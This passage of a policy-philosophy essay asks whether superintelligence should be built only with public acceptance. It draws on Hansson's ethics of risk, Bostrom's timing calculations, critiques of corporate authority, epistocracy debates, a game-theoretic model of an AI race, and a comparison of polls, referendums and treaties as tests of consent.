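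It is less clear that everyone's vote should count equally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule under which a person's vote weighs more the more a decision affects them. Young people have the most years to lose in a catastrophe and dying people have the most to gain from a quick cure, so both could claim extra weight, and they might vote in opposite ways. Another rule gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Votes would then reflect how much people care about an issue as well as their opinion on it, since people who opposed superintelligence but cared more about rent could use their votes on rent.

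### Consent to risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a reason why a private invention might need other people's agreement. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004), he starts from the premise that people have a prima facie right not to have others put their health or property at risk. The right holds unless something overrides it. Anyone who imposes a risk on a person must therefore justify exposing that particular person to it, and showing that total benefits exceed total risks is not enough.

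Hansson illustrates the difference with a gas leak in a factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so simple addition favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

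The argument for requiring public acceptance rests on the premise that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without either their consent or a justification that respects each of them. The second premise is that developers of superintelligence would impose a risk of death on everyone without consent or such a justification. The conclusion is that they should not proceed.

Requiring actual consent from each person would forbid nearly all innovation, because anyone could veto another person's car or coal fire. Hansson accepts this objection and says the result would be "a society of stalemates". Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, does not help much, because people with different attitudes to risk would choose different rules.

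Hansson considers several rules instead. If benefits to anyone could outweigh a risk, a factory could poison its neighbours for the national good. If each person had to benefit from each risk, all traffic would have to stop. Letting people trade only identical risks, as drivers do, would rule out more complicated exchanges, such as one in which I live near the factory that makes your goods and you live near the one that makes mine. A system that merely left everyone better off could still put nearly all the danger on the poor. He therefore settles on the rule that one person may expose another to a risk only within a fair system of sharing risks, and only if that system benefits the person exposed.

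This rule does not require a vote, but superintelligence meets it poorly at present. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but a few companies would impose this risk on billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them. Those people have no guarantee of a fair share of the gains. Public acceptance would be good evidence that the arrangement benefits people, because they know their own interests and tolerance for danger better than a developer does. Hansson's rule therefore supports asking the public but does not give them a strict veto.

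### What waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could work to almost everyone's advantage even if it were very dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 with it, because everyone's risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when:

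(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the risk would have to be below 33%. Bostrom's more elaborate models account for safety research and people's reluctance to risk their lives, and in many of them the best choice is to wait months or a few years.

These averages hide differences in what people stand to lose, as Bostrom acknowledges. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should, on self-interest alone, prefer an earlier launch. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's remaining life. By the same formula, someone with five years left gains life expectancy at any risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. A public veto would therefore let healthy people block a launch that dying people would want despite the risk.

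This objection is serious because the status quo isn't neutral. But the death toll can also be used to estimate how much safety would justify a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. A year of research that reduced it to 9% would justify the delay. (Delay looks worse in Bostrom's own timing models, partly because they assume that one person in 40 dies each year, when the true figure is about one in 130.) A veto that lasted for decades after safety research had stopped making progress would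 be much harder to defend.

The surgical comparison also supports asking first, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. But superintelligence would be a single operation on everyone, so any decision must overrule either the willing or the unwilling. Hansson's approach favours the unwilling, because the developer would be imposing a danger, while nobody imposes old age. A government that forbids a cure is also doing something to the people who need it, though, which weakens this argument.

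Older people also don't seem to want the gamble. In American polls, they favor regulating AI more than young people do. They may misjudge their own interests, or they may care about their grandchildren's future. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive, a standpoint he says in a LessWrong discussion of the paper he would not endorse all things considered.

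Future generations have no vote under any of these arrangements. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all affected principle. A common reason for this view is that large decisions change who is born, so nobody can later complain of having been made worse off. If future people's interests do count, they mostly favour delay, because extinction would prevent those people from existing. Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. But a permanent ban might deprive future generations of much better lives.

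### Private companies and public authority

Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he wanted the governance of such systems to be "widely and fairly shared". An opinion piece in Truthdig, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wanted their systems.

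Such complaints rest on the argument that making an irreversible decision about everyone's future is an exercise of political power, which needs authorisation from the people subject to it. A company's shareholders and customers can't give that authorisation on behalf of everyone else, so the company has no right to decide alone.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a privately built AGI would by default serve either the chief executive or whatever arrangements govern the company. The chief executive might use it to outwit the board, but even if not, the largest shareholders would hold power close to that of a world government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) observes that a leading developer already trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and can change the terms of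 access on its own. Greater openness would not solve the problem, because a company can explain its rules in full without becoming accountable to the people they affect, as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues about Anthropic's published principles for its models.

The best reply to the case for requiring public acceptance is that elected governments could stop AI companies and have chosen not to, so voters have already consented through their representatives. The law generally permits whatever it doesn't forbid. But inaction is weak evidence of consent when most voters want more regulation than they have. The government's decisions may also be hidden from voters. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* criticises an executive order by President Trump under which agencies would work with the companies that designed the models,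 using a classified testing process to decide which ones to release. Voters can't judge officials on decisions they never see, and people outside the United States can't vote those officials out.

An open vote in Congress to permit superintelligence would give a company the kind of authority it now lacks, at least within the United States, even if polls showed that most people disagreed. The argument about private power therefore supports requiring explicit public authorisation, which a legislature can give.

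In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI doesn't need this to be legitimate, that it duplicates existing government, and that it uses up resources in ways that create injustice. He also expects it to create its own moral blind spots, and considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make government agencies and executives more democratic. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply that eight common sceptical arguments look plausible but rest on misconceptions, while granting that democratisation may have drawbacks.

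Himmelreich's objections are strongest against consulting the public on how a chatbot should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A single decision on whether to permit superintelligence would take far less of people's time, and it wouldn't duplicate existing work in the United States because no agency there is responsible for making that decision. His alternative is still reasonable, since a regulator that answered to the legislature might handle the details better than a referendum.

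### Do voters know enough?

Many Americans did not know in 2025 that companies were trying to build superintelligence. The philosopher Jason Brennan would see this as a reason to keep the decision away from them. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) argues that citizens have a right to competent government, that universal suffrage violates it, and that in most cases only sufficiently competent citizens should vote. Brennan concedes that such a system, which he calls epistocracy, is also unjust, because reasonable people could object to how it distributes power, but he thinks it is less unjust than universal suffrage.

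*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* replies that a smaller electorate can't guarantee competent decisions either. It argues that political parties should take most of the responsibility for competent decisions by offering only sound policies, so that voters can choose competently without much expertise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) collects three further replies. Daniel Viehoff holds that one can trust experts and still deny that knowledge gives them a right to rule. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions have to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group deliberating together outperforms individual experts.

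The October 2025 statement limits the harm that public ignorance could do, because it requires scientists' agreement that a system is safe as well as public acceptance. An ill-informed public could only delay a safe system by refusing it, since public approval would not be enough to allow a system that scientists considered dangerous.

If power over others requires competence, as Brennan argues, then developers who admit they have no plan for controlling a superintelligence aren't qualified to decide for the public either. Hansson adds that laypeople have to allow for the chance that the experts are wrong, which may be the largest part of the risk from a layperson's point of view. A layperson can therefore be more cautious than a safety researcher without being irrational.

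### Would acceptance make the rules last?

Rules on superintelligence would have to survive decades of elections and lobbying. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise governance as legitimate when it seems reasoned, they can identify who made it, and someone has to answer for it. If people are more willing to obey and defend rules they see as legitimate, rules with public acceptance should last longer. *Democratising AI* describes legitimacy as accepting that the process was fair and well considered, which people can do even if they dislike the outcome.

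The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Laws and technical obstacles have probably done more to restrain heritable gene editing than the demand for societal consensus has. The prediction also matters more for a ban than for permission, because a ban has to last indefinitely, while permission to build a superintelligence only has to last until someone builds one.

Another problem with valuing public acceptance only for its effects is that persuasion would work as well as consultation. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and stop it. A successful advertising campaign would satisfy the argument about lasting rules, but not the other three arguments.

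### A country that waits for its public

One objection to a national veto is that another country might build superintelligence instead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection soon after the October 2025 statement, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Critics later raised the same objection to the Sanders–Casar bill.

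*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to ask when a moratorium would serve a country's own interest. Seven researchers wrote it, including Anthony Aguirre and a colleague from the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with harm *C* to both countries. The variable σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

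Racing buys speed. Between equally capable states, with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), one that pauses while the other races sees its chance of winning fall from 50% to about 18%. Even so, if the other state pauses, it is better to pause as well when:

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For equal rivals, the paper's three sets of assumptions give these thresholds, with a safe win as the unit:

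| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so the outcome depends on diplomacy and inspections. When one state is far ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up.

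A moratorium therefore depends mainly on how much harm governments expect from losing control, and a government that expected extinction would put that harm well above any of these thresholds. The paper uses public opinion only as part of its evidence that the perceived harm is rising, not as a term in its equations. Fear of job losses would not raise the harm expected from losing control, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence could put people out of work.

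The model supports a public veto even less than this suggests. In the model, pausing means taking maximum precautions, which remove all the danger, and one of the states still ends up with a superintelligence. Once a system was safe, the advantage of winning would remain, and nothing in the model would give either state a reason to wait for its voters.

The model also covers only two states, and the paper expects that additional states would make a moratorium harder. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about an agreement between the two states that matter most, the United States and China. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks sceptics wrongly assume that the danger will stay as abstract as it is now. If progress is gradual, both governments will be able to see the danger in existing systems.

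Competition makes refusal riskier, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to companies. Annette Zimmermann, writing for Publix, criticises the idea that technology companies should decide alone because only they can win an "AI arms race" for everyone else. Voters themselves could weigh the risk of losing a race, as they do with other national security questions.

### Safe but unwanted, or wanted but unsafe

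Under the statement, the prohibition ends if scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public wants it. If neither condition is met, the prohibition stays, and all the arguments above support that outcome. The arguments conflict when only one condition is met.

| Argument | Safe but unwanted | Wanted but unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected should have a say | Do not build it | Build it, if people everywhere want it |
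| Imposing a risk needs consent or justification | Build it if the gains are shared fairly and everyone benefits | Do not build it, unless the gamble is fair and benefits each person |
| Companies lack authority | Build it only with public authorisation | Build it only with public authorisation |
| Acceptance makes rules last | Wait, or persuade people first | Expect support to collapse after an accident |

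The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey suggests that about half of American adults might object to a superintelligence even if it were safe. They could have good reasons, such as losing their work or living under whoever controlled the system. But a veto is hardest to defend in this case, because there would be no danger left to avoid, each day of delay would lead to deaths the system could have prevented, and rival countries would have a strong incentive to go ahead. A government could answer many of the objections by guaranteeing incomes and limiting the owners' power, and then ask the public again. If people still refused, the all-affected principle would support them, but Hansson's rule probably would not.

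The public might also accept superintelligence before the safety condition is met, if voters feared losing to China or if dying patients and their families campaigned for a quick launch. Sixty per cent of voters could then gamble with the lives of the other 40%, and of children too young to vote. Of the four democratic arguments, only the one about risk gives the minority a claim against the majority, and even that claim would be weaker if the gamble benefited nearly everyone, as Bostrom's calculation suggests it might. The safety condition therefore limits what a majority may authorise, as a constitutional right does.

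In practice the two conditions would overlap, because nobody is likely to prove that a superintelligence is perfectly safe. Even if scientists agreed that the risk of extinction was 2%, that would not settle whether the risk was low enough. The answer depends on how people weigh the risk of extinction against the prospect of longer lives, and scientists have no special authority to make that judgement. The public would have to help decide what counted as safe, as well as whether it wanted superintelligence.

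### How could anyone tell that the public had accepted it?

A law could use several tests of acceptance, and they satisfy different arguments.

| Test | Say for everyone affected | Consent to risk | Public authority | Lasting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll above a set threshold | No | Evidence only | No | Hardly |
| Vote in a legislature | Citizens only, indirectly | Only if the law shares risks and gains fairly | Yes | Until the next majority |
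| Referendum | Voters in one country | Not for the minority without safeguards | Yes, if binding | Probably |
| Citizens' assembly | No | Can examine the justification | Only if a law grants it | Only if the public trusts it |
| Agreement among states | Closest, if governments represent their people | Could set fair shares worldwide | Yes, if states ratify it | While members comply |

A poll is the cheapest test of public acceptance and the easiest to manipulate. Besides choosing a favourable wording, a developer could commission polls until one showed majority acceptance. Suppose that 48% of people would accept superintelligence, the law requires a majority, and each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points. A single poll has about a 13% chance of showing a majority, and ten polls have about a 75% chance of including at least one that does. A law that used polls would have to fix the wording,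 the pollster and the date in advance.

A legislature can attach conditions that a yes-or-no vote cannot, such as compensation for people who lose their jobs, so it is the best body to meet Hansson's demand for a fair system. A referendum gives voters a more direct say, and politicians would probably find its result harder to ignore, but it is also the test most open to Brennan's objection. Holding a citizens' assembly first would help address that objection, but the public has not authorized the assembly's members to make the decision themselves.

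Only an agreement among states could come close to giving everyone affected a say. The American–Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose would at first represent only about a fifth of the world's people, and China does not hold competitive national elections. Inspections could also leak sensitive information, and the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. To satisfy the all-affected principle, the agreement would need members from every region, and each member would need a way to find out what its people wanted.

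Any of these tests could be repeated until supporters of superintelligence won. They could lose nine votes and win the tenth, and opponents might then have no chance to reverse the result. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or approval in two votes several years apart, would reduce the risk that superintelligence is built because of a brief swing in opinion. But either rule would also let a minority delay it for everyone else, including people who could not expect to live until the second vote.
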